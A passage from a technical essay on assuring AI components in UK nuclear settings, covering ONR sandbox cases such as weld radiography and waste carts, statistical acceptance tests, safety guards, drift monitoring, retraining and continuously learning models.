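Suppose 200 parts have defects. The human inspectors, who currently detect around 90% of defective parts, would find about 180. With the AI as advisor, they still find about 180 even if its recommendations are useless, provided they keep inspecting everything they would have inspected without it. With the AI as supervisor, a defective part is found only if the AI selects it for inspection and the inspectors then detect the defect. If the AI selects 95% of the defective parts, 190 reach the inspectors, who find 90% of those, or 171.

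That figure assumes that the AI's misses are independent of the inspectors' misses. If the inspectors would have missed all ten parts that the AI leaves out, the total stays at 180, and if they would have found all ten, it falls to 170. Screening out parts never raises the total. The supervisor phase therefore needs its own requirement on missed defects, and a case for the advisor phase can't simply carry over.

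The difference between an advisor and a supervisor is larger under the regulators' advice to assume that a consequential AI component fails. If an advisor fails, the site loses some useful suggestions, but a failed supervisor might rule out every defective part, so that the inspectors would find none of them. The licensee would need another protection against those defects, or would have to confine the supervisor to parts whose failure does little harm.

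ONR and the Environment Agency suggest building up experience first on systems with no safety, security or environmental significance. In structural integrity work, they would let machine learning optimise safety margins for more significant components only if analysts treat the uncertainty conservatively. ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument for the most significant components. A phased plan for those components might reasonably stop at using machine learning in an advisory role.

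The advisor phase is also the best time to collect evidence. People still inspect all the usual parts, so the site can compare their findings with what the AI would have ruled out. This comparison mostly ends when the AI becomes supervisor, because defects in parts that nobody inspects go unreported. The site could keep inspecting a random sample of the parts the AI rules out, but it would lose some of the savings. The new inspection reports would also come mainly from parts the AI had selected, which is a good reason for the regulators' rule that old training data counts as inadequate in a new phase until someone shows otherwise.

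ONR applies the same approach to the controls around an AI system. During early sorting of waste, for example, operators could count how often the AI puts an item in the wrong category. They would begin with strict controls and relax those that prove unnecessarily onerous. This only works if the plant is designed so that controls can be relaxed later. Finding that a checking station is unnecessary saves little if it is built permanently into the conveyor.

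A site can also move from one phase to the next without anyone deciding to. The sandbox participants wanted users to begin with "a spirit of distrust" and suggested that a member of the expert panel might represent the AI's view in discussions. They also expected that operators might eventually have to justify overruling the AI. If inspectors must write a report whenever they inspect a part the AI advised them to skip, but not when they skip it, many will stop inspecting those parts. The AI would then be doing the supervisor's job under requirements written for an advisor.

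## Evidence that the system meets its requirements at the start

CD1 is the claim that the system meets its requirements when it enters service. A licensee can support it by measuring how well the AI component performs, or by showing that the whole system meets its requirements even when the AI component is wrong. The regulators have tended to favour the whole-system argument, but it is hard to make for some uses of AI.

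### Counting detected defects

Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C proposed the AI system for weld radiography in ONR's 2026 sandbox. It has to find pores, wormholes and places where the metal has not fused, because a bad weld could leak radioactive material. The target is to detect 90% of the defects that need action, at 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard.

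To support the target at 95% confidence, a test that allows no misses needs 29 defects. If the true detection rate is only 90%, the chance of detecting all of n independent defects is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.052 for 28 defects and 0.047 for 29. A system that detects 90% or fewer therefore has less than a 5% chance of detecting all 29. A test that allows one miss needs 46 defects, because the chance of at most one miss at a 90% detection rate is then 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.048.

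| Misses allowed | Defects needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

The smallest test would fail a system that detects 95% of defects, comfortably better than the target, more than three times out of four. After one miss, the developers would be tempted to add 17 more defects and treat the result as a test of 46 that allows one miss. With that second chance, a system with a true detection rate of 90% has about a 7% chance of passing, so passing no longer gives 95% confidence. The developers therefore have to choose the test before they see any results.

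Each defect also has to go through both AI components, the one that finds defects and the one that decides which need action. If each handled 90% of the bad welds correctly and their mistakes were independent, the pair would flag only 81%.

### How the inference breaks

The calculation assumes that the 29 defects are independent and that they represent the defects the system will meet in service. Both assumptions are easy to violate. If a technician takes five films of the same pore, the model will probably find it in all five or in none, so the five films provide little more evidence than one film would.

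Suppose the test set has 20 pores, 5 wormholes and 4 cases of poor fusion. Detecting all 29 defects supports a detection rate of at least 90% for that mixture, with 95% confidence. Detecting all four cases of poor fusion supports a rate of only about 47% for that type at the same confidence (0.47⁴ is about 0.05). If poor fusion is more common at the new plant, the overall figure could be badly misleading. Supporting a separate 90% claim for each type would take 29 defects of each, or 87 in total.

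Defects are scarce because manufacturers are good at welding. If 1 weld in 1,000 has a defect that needs action, the developers would have to collect about 29,000 films to find 29 such defects, and they need others for training. ONR advises them to consider, when they first define the system, whether data from other applications or synthetic images would be appropriate. Either choice brings back the problem of substitution. For example, a pore drawn by software has to stand in for a real one. Adelard warns that even detailed simulations simplify, and that nobody understands well how small inaccuracies in the data affect the resulting model.

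Someone also has to establish which films show defects. If radiographers do this and miss 10% of defects, those defects go unlabelled in the test. A perfect score then shows only that the AI system finds what radiographers find. Cutting open a sample of welds would show more reliably which ones have defects, but it destroys the welds.

A model can even pass the test by relying on an irrelevant feature. Adelard gives the example of a model for finding anomalies in medical scans, which could learn to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive examples. The same could happen if most of the defective welds came from one workshop that stamps its films. Developers often split a single collection into training and test data, so the stamp would appear in both, and the model could score 29 out of 29 without using the image of the weld.

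The sandbox's weld models had no defect-free films in their training or test data. A component that flagged every film would get a perfect score on that test. The result could support a claim about missed defects, but the developers would need a separate test on good welds to support a claim about false alarms.

### Two waste applications

The sandbox's other use case, waste characterisation, contained two applications with very different targets.

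In the first, an AI component analyses video of sludge as it drops, measures how much it deforms to indicate how runny it is, and advises an operator how far to fill a storage skip. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. This suits a site that uses the middle of the three readings, because the middle reading will be acceptable whenever at least two readings are. The target is stricter than being right two-thirds of the time on average. If errors are independent, a component with two-thirds accuracy would get at least two drops right in only 74% of sets, while one with 90% accuracy would do so in 97%.

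Errors may not be independent, since a dirty lens could spoil all three readings. The target has no confidence level yet, so it doesn't determine how many sets a test should include. The developers had not created the training data when ONR reported, but they would probably do so by dropping materials of known runniness from a test rig. They would then have to show that real sludge behaves like those materials on camera.

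The second application separates intermediate-level from low-level waste. An AI component replaces a manual step by picking out particular items by sight, and a conventional gamma detector checks their radioactivity. The existing manual process sends no items to the wrong category, and the aim is to match that while sorting faster. The AI component currently detects about 80% of the items it should.

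These figures are compatible only if something else deals with the other 20%. As ONR describes the process, the gamma detector checks items that the AI component has identified. It would catch a harmless item picked out by mistake but would miss a radioactive item left in the pile, unless the site also measured the pile. Testing also can't show that the system meets a target of zero errors. After 3,000 items with no errors, the site could claim at 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

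### Why the AI component got no reliability figure

Participants in the 2023 sandbox concluded that a licensee could not currently make a numerical reliability claim for the AI component of the robotic glovebox, and that reliability figures might encourage the wrong behaviour. ONR and the Environment Agency note that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a grade for the reliability of safety functions, had also failed.

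The weld target doesn't really contradict this, because it applies to a fixed model with one narrow task, and people can check the model's answers fairly easily. The target is also modest. To show at 95% confidence that a component fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, its developers would need 2,995 successes in a row, in independent tests that represent every condition in which the component might have to work.

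In a road example from 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a plausible claim for the technology of the time would be that an AI tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians visible for at least one second. It would then miss one in five, which is 200 times the rate of one in 1,000. They also raise the problem of relating a sensor's benchmark scores to its rate of failure per demand in service.

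Engineers testing conventional software can usually reason about how it behaves at values they haven't tested. If a thermostat turns the heating on at 18.9 degrees and off at 21.1, they can inspect the code and be fairly confident about what it does at 10. Adelard explains that AI models can fail far from any boundary a tester would think to check. A cart's model might detect a person at 4 metres and at 6 metres but miss the same person at 5.

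UK nuclear practice normally requires a computer-based safety system to have evidence of excellent production, from the specification to the finished product, and an independent assessment of that product. AI weakens both, because good development practice doesn't reliably remove errors from a trained model, and independent assessors can do little except run more tests.

### Assuming that the AI component fails

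ONR and the Environment Agency therefore suggest judging success by whether the whole system meets its functional requirements. They advise setting the failure probability of a consequential AI component to 1, a conservative rule meant to last until there is a good way to assess the uncertainty.

Suppose a separate protection stops the waste cart when the model fails to detect a person, and this protection fails once in 1,000 demands. If the analyst could claim that the model fails once in 100 encounters, independently of the protection, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 100,000 per encounter. With the model's failure probability set to 1, the chance of both failing is 1 in 1,000, and the claim depends entirely on the protection.

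The rule is useful because nobody needs to defend the figure of 1 in 100. But the protection's figure must hold in the conditions that make the model fail. If steam obscures the camera's view and also disrupts the protective sensor, a test of that sensor in clean air isn't good evidence. The analyst also has to decide what failure means, because a model that never detects people causes different problems from one that suddenly turns the cart towards a wall. The regulators want analysts to assume that significant unintended consequences have happened too.

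Adelard's 2026 research describes three claims that a licensee might make about the failures of an AI component:

- The system can tolerate them, because no possible output causes a hazard.
- They could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system or its operators prevent it.
- They leave some risk, but using AI removes a greater one.

The first two fit well with a failure probability of 1. The third is much harder to combine with it, because a component that always fails usually does not reduce risk.

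Even a perfectly protected system needs some evidence that its AI component works. Adelard points out that if every output within a given range is safe, a random number generator would be safe too. The licensee still has to show that the AI component is better than the alternatives, as ALARP requires. Measured performance can support that claim, even if the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

### The guard architecture

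The 2021 templates set out an argument for preventing harm when an AI sensor fails. Guards are separate monitors that check the sensor or its surroundings and can force a safe state. The argument combines a claim about the sensor with claims that the guards detect when the system is leaving a permitted region and that recovery actions bring it back.

Designers first choose the permitted region, which must be both safe and useful. A parked cart is usually safe but moves no drums. For a moving cart, the region might cover driving at up to 0.5 metres per second in a well-lit, steam-free corridor with clear space ahead.

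Bloomfield and colleagues keep AI out of the guards in their example. People need more confidence in the guards than in the sensor. Conventional engineering can provide that confidence only if the guards are simple enough to analyse.

#### Environmental guards

An environmental guard checks whether conditions are suitable for the model. Large changes are fairly easy to detect. A light meter can stop the cart in a dark corridor, and a humidity sensor can stop it in steam. Participants in the 2023 sandbox thought it would be difficult to train an AI system to recognise a failed camera or lamp, so they wanted non-AI protection for these faults.

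Subtle changes are harder to detect. If workers start wearing green overalls, for example, the light meter will give the same reading. One way to detect such changes is to train the model to produce a confidence value c, between 0 and 1, along with its prediction P. During training, the method replaces P with cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the correct answer, before it calculates the error. If T is 1, P is 0.2 and c is 0.3, the adjusted prediction is 0.76, which is much closer to T. A low c reduces the error on difficult images, and a separate penalty discourages low values elsewhere. In service, a low c can warn that an image is unlike the training data.

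The value of c isn't a probability, so engineers have to find a suitable threshold by testing, and do so again whenever the model changes. The guard also learned from the same data as the model, so it may have the same blind spots. Adelard advised in 2026 against relying heavily on monitors of this kind.

#### Health guards

A health guard looks for signs that the model is performing poorly. One version makes copies of an image with slight changes, mainly to the features that most influenced the output, and counts how many copies produce the same answer. If only 62 out of 100 still give "no person", the answer is unstable and the guard might slow the cart.

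This method works without access to the model's internals, but it needs time to process the copies. It also can't detect a mistake that the model repeats on every copy. For example, a model trained without examples of kneeling people might return "no person" for all 100 copies.

#### Behaviour guards

A behaviour guard checks what the system is about to do. For the cart, it could limit the speed and use a laser range finder to block forward movement when anything is too close. The range finder can't distinguish a person from a drum, but the cart can stop for both. Guards are practical when it is easier to recognise a dangerous action than to work out the right one.

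At 0.5 metres per second the cart needs 0.35 metres to stop, and R requires it to stay 0.5 metres from a person. The guard must therefore act when the person is at least 0.85 metres away, if it reacts as quickly as the model. People sometimes step out 1 metre ahead, so a limit of 0.9 metres would work. A limit of 3 metres would be safer in theory, but the cart might stop at every door frame, which could lead someone to switch the guard off.

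Other mistakes stay within the limits. If the model drives the cart slowly and smoothly to the wrong store, neither the speed limit nor the range finder will stop it.

#### Recovery actions

Detection helps only if a safe response follows. The templates list several recovery actions: overriding the steering, continuing at reduced speed or capability, pausing in a recoverable state, and abandoning the task. The cart might slow down in poor light and stop if its range finder detects an obstacle.

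Bloomfield and colleagues use conventional software for these actions, for the same reason they keep AI out of the guards. ONR and the Environment Agency add that the system should reach the safe state automatically and leave the operator enough time for an informed decision. But stopping isn't always safe. For example, a cart carrying a highly radioactive drum shouldn't stop for an hour beside an occupied office.

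#### The claim that the guards are enough

A licensee could prove that every guard meets its specification and still have an unsafe cart, so the argument needs a side-claim that the sensor, guards and recovery actions together provide the required property. Bloomfield and colleagues regard the reasoning behind this side-claim as the important part of the template, since the structure is unremarkable.

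The cart could hit a worker even when all the guards work as designed. For example, a worker might be kneeling in the corridor on a bright day, below the range finder's beam. The range finder would detect nothing, and the light meter and humidity sensor would read normally even if the model gave a stable wrong answer. The licensee has to search for cases like this, starting with the hazards, and add protection where it finds them, such as a lower beam in this case.

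The side-claim also requires the model and guards not to fail for the same reason. They might share a power supply, a camera or an incorrect assumption about the corridor. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate the effect of shared failures for five sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9 (false alarms lower precision and misses lower recall). If the sensors are independent, a majority vote raises both figures to 0.991. If all five make the same mistakes, both figures stay at 0.9, no better than a single sensor.

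The initial evidence also needs to cover timing and side effects. The cart travels another metre while a guard takes two seconds to analyse an image, and an emergency stop could tip a badly loaded drum.

### The research published in April 2026

The two Adelard reports that ONR published in April 2026 support this approach through analysis, without testing a guarded system. They conclude that AI components can't currently achieve the reliability of conventional software. According to ONR's summary, research has not yet found suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. The summary also says that AI can work in a wide range of nuclear applications when combined with non-AI technology. ONR now sees signs that good architecture may allow licensees to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

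Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first phase of the work. It recommends developing assurance methods for AI with limited control before attempting full autonomy.

The *Route Map* also rates risk by how serious a failure would be and whether guards or people would detect it. For a safety-critical function, the risk is medium if failures are detectable and high if they are not. Adelard leaves out the frequency of failure because it may be hard to estimate for AI.

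The evidence a licensee can use for CD1 depends largely on how easily a failure can be detected. A range finder can detect that the cart is too close to someone, whatever the model got wrong. But no simple guard can distinguish a radiograph with a missed defect from one that the AI system has correctly cleared. The weld case therefore depends much more on the 29 defects, the radiographer's sample of cleared films, and any later test of the weld itself.

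## Evidence that it will keep meeting them through change

CF1 is more manageable for a waste cart with a frozen model, because the model changes only when people decide to replace it. But the cart's other parts and its surroundings still change, and someone will eventually want a better model. Most of the evidence for CF1 is therefore about how the site notices and handles changes.

### Three claims about change

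Bloomfield and colleagues based their argument for CF1 on *Open systems dependability* (2018), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to BSI's summary of the British edition, open systems are those whose boundaries, functions and structure change over time, and which different people describe differently. The cart becomes an open system as soon as the site adds a second corridor or a new terminal.

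IEC includes a sample case with separate arguments for building consensus, achieving accountability, responding to failures and accommodating change. Bloomfield and colleagues use three claims instead:

| Claim | What it means for the cart | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed changes are adequate | The people affected have agreed on the right change, with sound requirements for it | Impact and risk assessments, plans for retesting |
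| Changes are implemented and deployed correctly | Engineers build the agreed change, and the carts receive it safely | Regression tests, trials, a release plan, a signed update of the case |
| The change infrastructure is adequate | The site can notice that it needs a change, and can handle it | Change procedures, minutes of safety reviews, incident and audit records |

The claim about infrastructure has to include noticing that a change is needed. Otherwise, a site that never agreed to any change would satisfy the claims about agreement and implementation, even if the cart's brake pads wore down to the metal. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, for example, checking incident reports to see whether assumptions about the frequency of hazards still hold. If the hazard analysis assumed that people step out in front of the cart twice a day and the reports show twenty times, the site needs to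 act even though nothing has broken.

The argument also depends on CD1, although the published diagram shows the two claims side by side. It works like a proof by induction: the cart met R at the start, each change leaves it meeting R, so it still meets R. If CD1 was false, even perfect change control would leave the original fault in place.

### Immediate, medium and longer-term responses

The site has to notice a problem and respond to it before the cart stops meeting R. The templates' second time split therefore sorts changes by urgency. One burnt-out lamp could require all three kinds of response. The cart's light-meter guard has to stop it at once. Over the next few weeks, an electrician fits a different type of lamp because the old type is no longer on sale, and engineers test the model under the new light. Over the following year, the site changes its maintenance rules so that nobody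 replaces lamps in that corridor without telling the engineers.

Each response needs its own evidence. A test record can show that the cart stops in the dark. Records of earlier changes can show how long the site takes to choose and test a replacement. For the slowest changes, the best evidence may be meeting minutes showing that people held the reviews and acted on them. Changes to shared infrastructure usually take longer, because all the organisations that share it have to agree.

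### Monitoring for drift

Drift is hard to measure directly because nobody labels the images the camera takes in service. For the cart, a useful substitute is how often its range-finder guard stops it for a person before the model reacts.

*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes a scheme by Denney and Pai that builds such an indicator from measures, a metric, a threshold and a period of exposure. For the site, the measures are guard stops and encounters with people, and the metric is guard stops per 1,000 encounters. The site might set the threshold at six and the period at one month.

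Suppose that the site's carts have 1,000 encounters a month in total, that two normally end in a guard stop, and that the stops are independent. If the alarm goes off at six stops in a month, chance alone will trigger it in about 1.7% of healthy months, or about once every five years. If drift triples the rate of stops, the alarm has a 55% chance of going off in the first month and a 91% chance of going off by the end of the third. A threshold of four would raise the first-month chance to 85%, but it would also cause a false alarm about every seven months. Diemert allows several categories, such as "Ok", "Warning" and "Danger", so the site could investigate at four stops and slow the carts at six.

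An alarm is much more useful if the case links it to a particular claim, because people can then trace upwards to see what else is in doubt. The links for the cart might look like this:

| What the site measures | Threshold for action | Claim that the alarm undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance, monthly | 0.45 metres (the cart fails R above 0.5) | The brakes will last until the next service |
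| Light in the corridor | The darkest level in the training images | Conditions match the training data |
| Guard stops | Six per 1,000 encounters | The model detects people as well as it did in testing |
| Fingerprint of the model file | Any difference from the approved file | The model in service is the one that engineers tested |

More frequent guard stops weaken different parts of the case depending on whether the safety argument relies on the model. If that argument assumes that the model always fails, the extra stops weaken only the argument that the cart is better than the alternatives, since a cart that keeps stopping delivers fewer drums. If the safety argument relies on the model's detection rate, the extra stops weaken it too. In either case, engineers should check whether the cause of the stops also affects the guard. Dark clothing, for example, might reflect less of the range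 finder's beam.

ONR and the Environment Agency recommend diverse monitoring systems that can put the AI component into a safe or slow mode when it leaves its permitted limits. They also found a possible gap in good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI systems.

This gap is clear in the weld application, which has no equivalent of a range finder to catch misses. In the earlier batch of 1,000 films, the AI system cleared 923, including 3 with unacceptable defects. A radiographer who checks 50 cleared films at random has about a 15% chance of finding at least one of the three. If the system deteriorates and misses nine, the chance rises to only 39%, so several batches could go by before anyone noticed.

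Taking a fresh radiograph of a reference weld with known defects, using today's equipment, is a better check than running the original test films through the system again. A frozen model normally gives the same output for the same file, so rerunning the films would show whether the model had changed but would give no evidence about the X-ray machine. The two regulators similarly suggest calibrating an AI system's outputs against a benchmark, provided that the benchmark remains valid.

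### A retrained model, from alarm to approval

Suppose the site has six carts. In March the laundry replaces the white overalls with dark green ones, and that month the carts have seven guard stops, five of them for workers in green. The immediate response is to slow the carts. The engineers then propose retraining the model with pictures of people in green overalls.

#### Agreeing the change

The cheapest solution may be to bring back the white overalls, which wouldn't require a new model. But suppose visiting contractors also wear dark clothing, so the site decides to retrain the model.

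The engineers now have to decide how much to retest. In its 2026 sandbox, ONR called for a proportionate impact assessment instead of complete revalidation after every change. The assessment determines whether a change affects the system's inputs, the quality of its data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. This applies to unintentional changes, such as a shift in the data, as well as planned ones. ONR leaves the details to the dutyholder.

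For the retrained model, the answers might be:

- **Inputs**: The camera and its settings stay the same.
- **Data**: The developers have added 4,000 images, and someone has to check the labels.
- **Model behaviour**: Retraining could alter the output for any image, so the engineers have to repeat all the detection tests.
- **Safety functions**: The new model takes 0.1 seconds longer to react. At 0.5 metres per second this adds 5 centimetres to the stopping distance, which R allows, but the engineers have to repeat the timing tests.

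The tests of the drum tray and the route-change terminals remain valid. A proportionate assessment avoids repeating them, but it relies on the engineers knowing which components depend on each other. If they have forgotten that the tray sensor shares a processor with the model, they will wrongly leave the sensor out of the assessment.

#### The risk of not updating

Bloomfield and colleagues want the site to weigh the risk of updating against that of leaving the system alone. Suppose the present model leads to six guard stops per 1,000 encounters now that people wear green. The engineers expect the new model to bring the rate back to two, but they see a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would raise it to 20. The new model's expected rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20, or 2.9, which is less than half the present rate.

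The average isn't decisive, because a hidden fault might affect people the guard can't detect, such as someone kneeling below its beam. But it does show that waiting has a downside, which sites can easily overlook because a change needs an assessment and a signature, while doing nothing usually needs neither. A dated record of why the site declined or postponed an update would be useful evidence for CF1.

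#### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a change hasn't made something worse. For a retrained model, Bloomfield and colleagues expect such tests to show that it performs as well as the old version. An overall score isn't enough to show this, because it can rise even when the new model misses people the old one detected. Suppose the old model detects people in 950 of 1,000 test images and the new one in 960. The new model could have succeeded on 35 images where the old one failed, and failed on 25 where the old one succeeded. Most of those 25 might show people kneeling. The engineers should therefore compare results for each group of images and examine every image in which only the old model detected a person.

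Matching the old model also isn't sufficient if the old model no longer performs well enough. The test set has to include people in green overalls, and the new model has to meet R.

Developers often train several candidates and keep the best. If each of ten inadequate models independently has a 5% chance of passing the acceptance test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Developers should use one set of images to choose a candidate and a previously unused set for the acceptance test.

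#### Staged release and mixed versions

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a phased release because the full effect of a change to a machine learning component may be hard to determine beforehand. If the site put the new model on one cart for a month, that cart would have only about 167 encounters. Even if the new model were as bad as the old one, there would be a 37% chance of no guard stops. A month's trial on one cart can therefore reveal a gross fault but may miss a moderate one.

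The engineers can learn more by first running the new model on all six carts, where it receives the images while the old model keeps control. This gives them 1,000 encounters in a month and a list of every disagreement between the two models. It doesn't test what happens when the new model brakes, so they still need the trial on one cart.

During the release, both versions are in service, and the site has to show that they are safe together. An old cart and a new one might meet at a junction and each wait for the other to move, leaving two radioactive drums beside an occupied office. With two versions there are three pairings to test (old with old, new with new, and old with new), and with four there are ten, which is a good reason to finish one release before starting another. A worker who learns that new carts reliably stop for green overalls may also step in front of an old one. The site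 could mark the carts clearly or keep the versions in different corridors, and every incident record should include the version.

#### Updating and approving the case

Bloomfield and colleagues put updating and approving the case at the end of the change process, but they advise identifying early which evidence will need replacing. Otherwise the engineers may discover after the release that they never collected evidence the case requires. With a staged release, a single approval at the end would also come too late for the workers who meet the first cart, so the site needs one approval for the trial and another for the whole fleet.

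The 2023 sandbox recommended locking down AI algorithms and controlling modifications to them. On a licensed nuclear site, Licence Condition 22 already governs modifications to existing plant. The revised case should identify the new model file, replace the old detection results and explain why the remaining evidence still applies. In the 2021 templates, retesting doesn't necessarily resolve the defeater, or doubt, that a change has introduced unintended behaviour, so the defeater may have to stay in the diagram for the approvers to judge.

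### Moving the model to a new use

Moving a model to another site or task is a larger change than retraining it, even if the model file stays the same. Under the 2023 sandbox's rule, old training data counts as inadequate after a transfer. This puts the burden of proof on the dutyholder, but it doesn't require the developers to start again.

Suppose a company wants to use a weld model from one plant at another, where the pipes are thicker. It could repeat the 29-defect test with defects from the new plant. If the model detects them all, retraining may be unnecessary. But companies often want to reuse a model because they have too few defects to train on, and the same shortage makes the test difficult.

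In 2026 ONR added that transferring a system to a new application requires reassessing the whole assurance case, including whether the system suits the new claim. General lessons from the first application can speed up the reassessment, but they may apply less well if people will depend more heavily on the AI in the new application.

The rule is also easy to sidestep by accident. Moving the cart to a site where everyone wears green would count as a transfer, but changing the overalls at the present site wouldn't, although both pose much the same problem for the model. Drift monitoring has to cover changes that nobody thinks of as a new use.

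### Cases that update from operating data

Engineers have often treated an assurance case as a document to finish before deployment. A dynamic assurance case, a term Denney and colleagues introduced in 2015, changes along with the system. In Diemert's account, it takes in new evidence and live indicators, and people reassess their confidence in the case whenever it changes. Engineers call the indicators that concern safety "safety performance indicators".

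One of Diemert's examples is safe.trAIn, a rail control system that uses AI. Its developers' software automatically adds new test results to the case, and indicators collected during operation help confirm or refute claims about the model's transparency. An independent authority still assesses each version of the case, focusing on the latest changes.

Some researchers go further and recalculate confidence automatically. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) does this with safety performance indicators, and describes earlier work that uses counts from operation to revise probabilities. Suppose the cart's starting estimate is based on 2 guard stops in 1,000 encounters. After a month with 7 stops in another 1,000, the estimate becomes 9 in 2,000, or 4.5 per 1,000. But if the starting estimate is based on ten years of data, with 240 stops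 in 120,000 encounters, the same month raises it only from 2 to 2.04 per 1,000. A long good record can make a new problem hard to see, so a calculation meant to detect drift has to give old data less weight.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic review, finds a broader pattern of "continuous recertification" in the research literature. Practice seems well behind the research. Diemert interviewed 19 people who work on assurance cases, and six gave a "live" model of assurance as a reason for preparing a case. All 19 had used some form of review to assess confidence in a case, but no more than two had used performance indicators. Thirteen named the extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence, and twelve inadequate guidance.

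Diemert recruited the participants through professional contacts, and only three had nuclear experience. The questions were about assessing confidence, so the count could miss people who track indicators for other purposes. Still, the count is strikingly low given that 90% of the 31 practitioners in an earlier survey by Doss and Kelly, which Diemert cites, recognised the importance of regularly re-evaluating a case.

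A nuclear licensee could adopt part of the idea without letting software approve anything. An alarm could automatically mark a claim as doubtful and slow the carts, but only a person with the proper authority could restore the claim.

### Who changes the change process?

Suppose the site sends every new model to a panel that meets once a quarter. This works until the supplier starts issuing urgent fixes every month, and then the site has to change its procedure. It therefore needs a second procedure for making such changes, and that one may become outdated too. If every procedure needs another above it, the argument for CF1 never ends.

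Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can become recursive, so they limit it. The case has to show that the site can modify its frameworks for changing the system and for changing the supporting infrastructure, but it makes no claims about the levels above those. They chose to stop there and did not prove that the higher levels are sound.

The choice is reasonable for a cart that will run for twenty years, because the site will revise its procedures only a limited number of times in that period. The site can also write one procedure that covers changes to itself, much as a constitution can contain the rules for amending it. Managers could use a weak procedure to weaken it further, but the site can reduce that danger by requiring independent review of any change to the procedure and approving the change under the old rules. Managers who wanted to abolish the stopping trials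 would then need approval from the people who run them.

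## Systems that keep learning after deployment

When the site retrains its carts' model, engineers choose the date of the change and test the new version before any cart uses it. A cart that learned in service would adjust its parameters after each encounter, so there would be no release date and nothing for a reviewer to approve. Adelard considers it infeasible to justify such systems in most cases, and most of its 2026 report assumes that training stops before deployment.

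### Three ways to run a model

Suppose six carts enter service with version 1 of a model that has passed the 500 stopping trials. How long the trial log stays useful depends on how the site runs the model.

| | What the trials describe | How long they are direct evidence about the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The exact model in every cart | Until the site replaces it, if conditions still match those in the trials |
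| Periodic retraining with approval | Version 1 only | Until version 2 enters service with its own trials |
| Continuous learning | The starting point of six models | Until the first update, perhaps within hours |

After a continuously learning cart's first update, the log describes a model that the cart no longer uses. Version 1 can still be substituted for a later version, but this relies on the side-claim that learning hasn't made stopping worse, which becomes harder to believe with every update. The carts also learn from meeting different people, so the site's six carts would soon have six different models, with fifteen possible pairings at a junction.

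Evidence about the brakes, the drum tray and the guards stays valid longer, if the learning can't alter them. Evidence about the learning procedure also stays valid, though a good procedure can still produce a bad model from bad data.

ONR and the Environment Agency list the level of continuous learning among the main factors that determine an AI system's risk, along with its authority and the significance of its task. But Diemert and Weber argue that what the learning is used for matters more than whether the system learns. In their example, a water heater learns which of several controller settings to use. Engineers have already shown that every setting is safe, so a poor choice could make the heater inefficient but not dangerous.

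### The argument by induction

Call the model that enters service V₀ and the model after n changes Vₙ. Written out in full, the inductive argument for CF1 is then:

- **Start**: The cart meets R with V₀.
- **Step**: If the cart meets R with Vₙ, and a permitted change turns Vₙ into Vₙ₊₁, the cart meets R with Vₙ₊₁.
- Therefore the cart meets R with every later version.

The logic is sound for any number of changes, but the difficulty of supporting the step depends on which changes the site permits. If the model is frozen, the site permits none, so the step is trivially true. Under periodic retraining, the site permits a change only after tests indicate that the new version meets R, so the step is as reliable as the tests. If the cart learns continuously, the site permits whatever update the software computes from the next image, which nobody has seen yet. Adelard concludes that the case would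 have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe.

The induction also runs over versions, not time. V₃ might meet R in March but fail to meet it in June because someone replaced the lamps, even though the model has not been updated. The licensee therefore needs a further claim that each version continues to meet R until the next one replaces it.

### How a small update can do damage

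A toy model shows why the step is hard to support. Suppose the cart scores each object by adding 0.6 times its contrast with the floor to 0.5 times its height, and stops for any score above 0.7. It stops for a reflection, and an update corrects the mistake by lowering the weight on contrast from 0.6 to 0.45.

| Object | Contrast | Height | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing worker | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
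| Kneeling worker | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Reflection | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The cart now ignores the reflection, as intended, and still stops for the standing worker. But it no longer stops for the kneeling worker, which the update was not meant to change. With two weights, an engineer can find this error in a minute. A real vision model may have millions of weights, and many of them affect the score of every image.

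Adelard expects any change to the data or training process to introduce some new errors and change or remove some old ones, in ways that nobody can feasibly predict. Even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a significantly different model.

A system that keeps learning in service needs a source of correct answers. Nobody labels the camera's images as the cart drives, so a designer might use the range finder's readings as labels. The model would then learn to detect an obstacle whenever the range finder does. But the range finder's beam passes above a kneeling worker, so each image of someone kneeling would train the model to treat the path as clear. The model would gradually learn to miss kneeling workers, and the range finder, which serves as the guard, would miss them too.

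An attacker could also influence what the system learns. Someone who can't access the model file might still be able to teach the cart a bad habit by carrying a particular object past it every day.

### Twenty updates, then sixty

Suppose each update has a 99% chance of preserving compliance, independently of the others. The chance that all n updates preserve it is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 82% for 20 updates and 55% for 60. At one update a week, the site would reach 60 updates in about fourteen months.

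A system that updates itself more often needs each update to be much safer. One cart has about 2,000 encounters a year. If it updated itself after each one, a 90% chance of unbroken compliance for a year would require a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 19,000 updates.

The 0.99 figure is illustrative, and a site would struggle to establish it. Supporting it at 95% confidence would take 299 updates without a failure, each followed by a reliable compliance check. At one update a week, that is nearly six years.

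The calculation also leaves out several things that matter:

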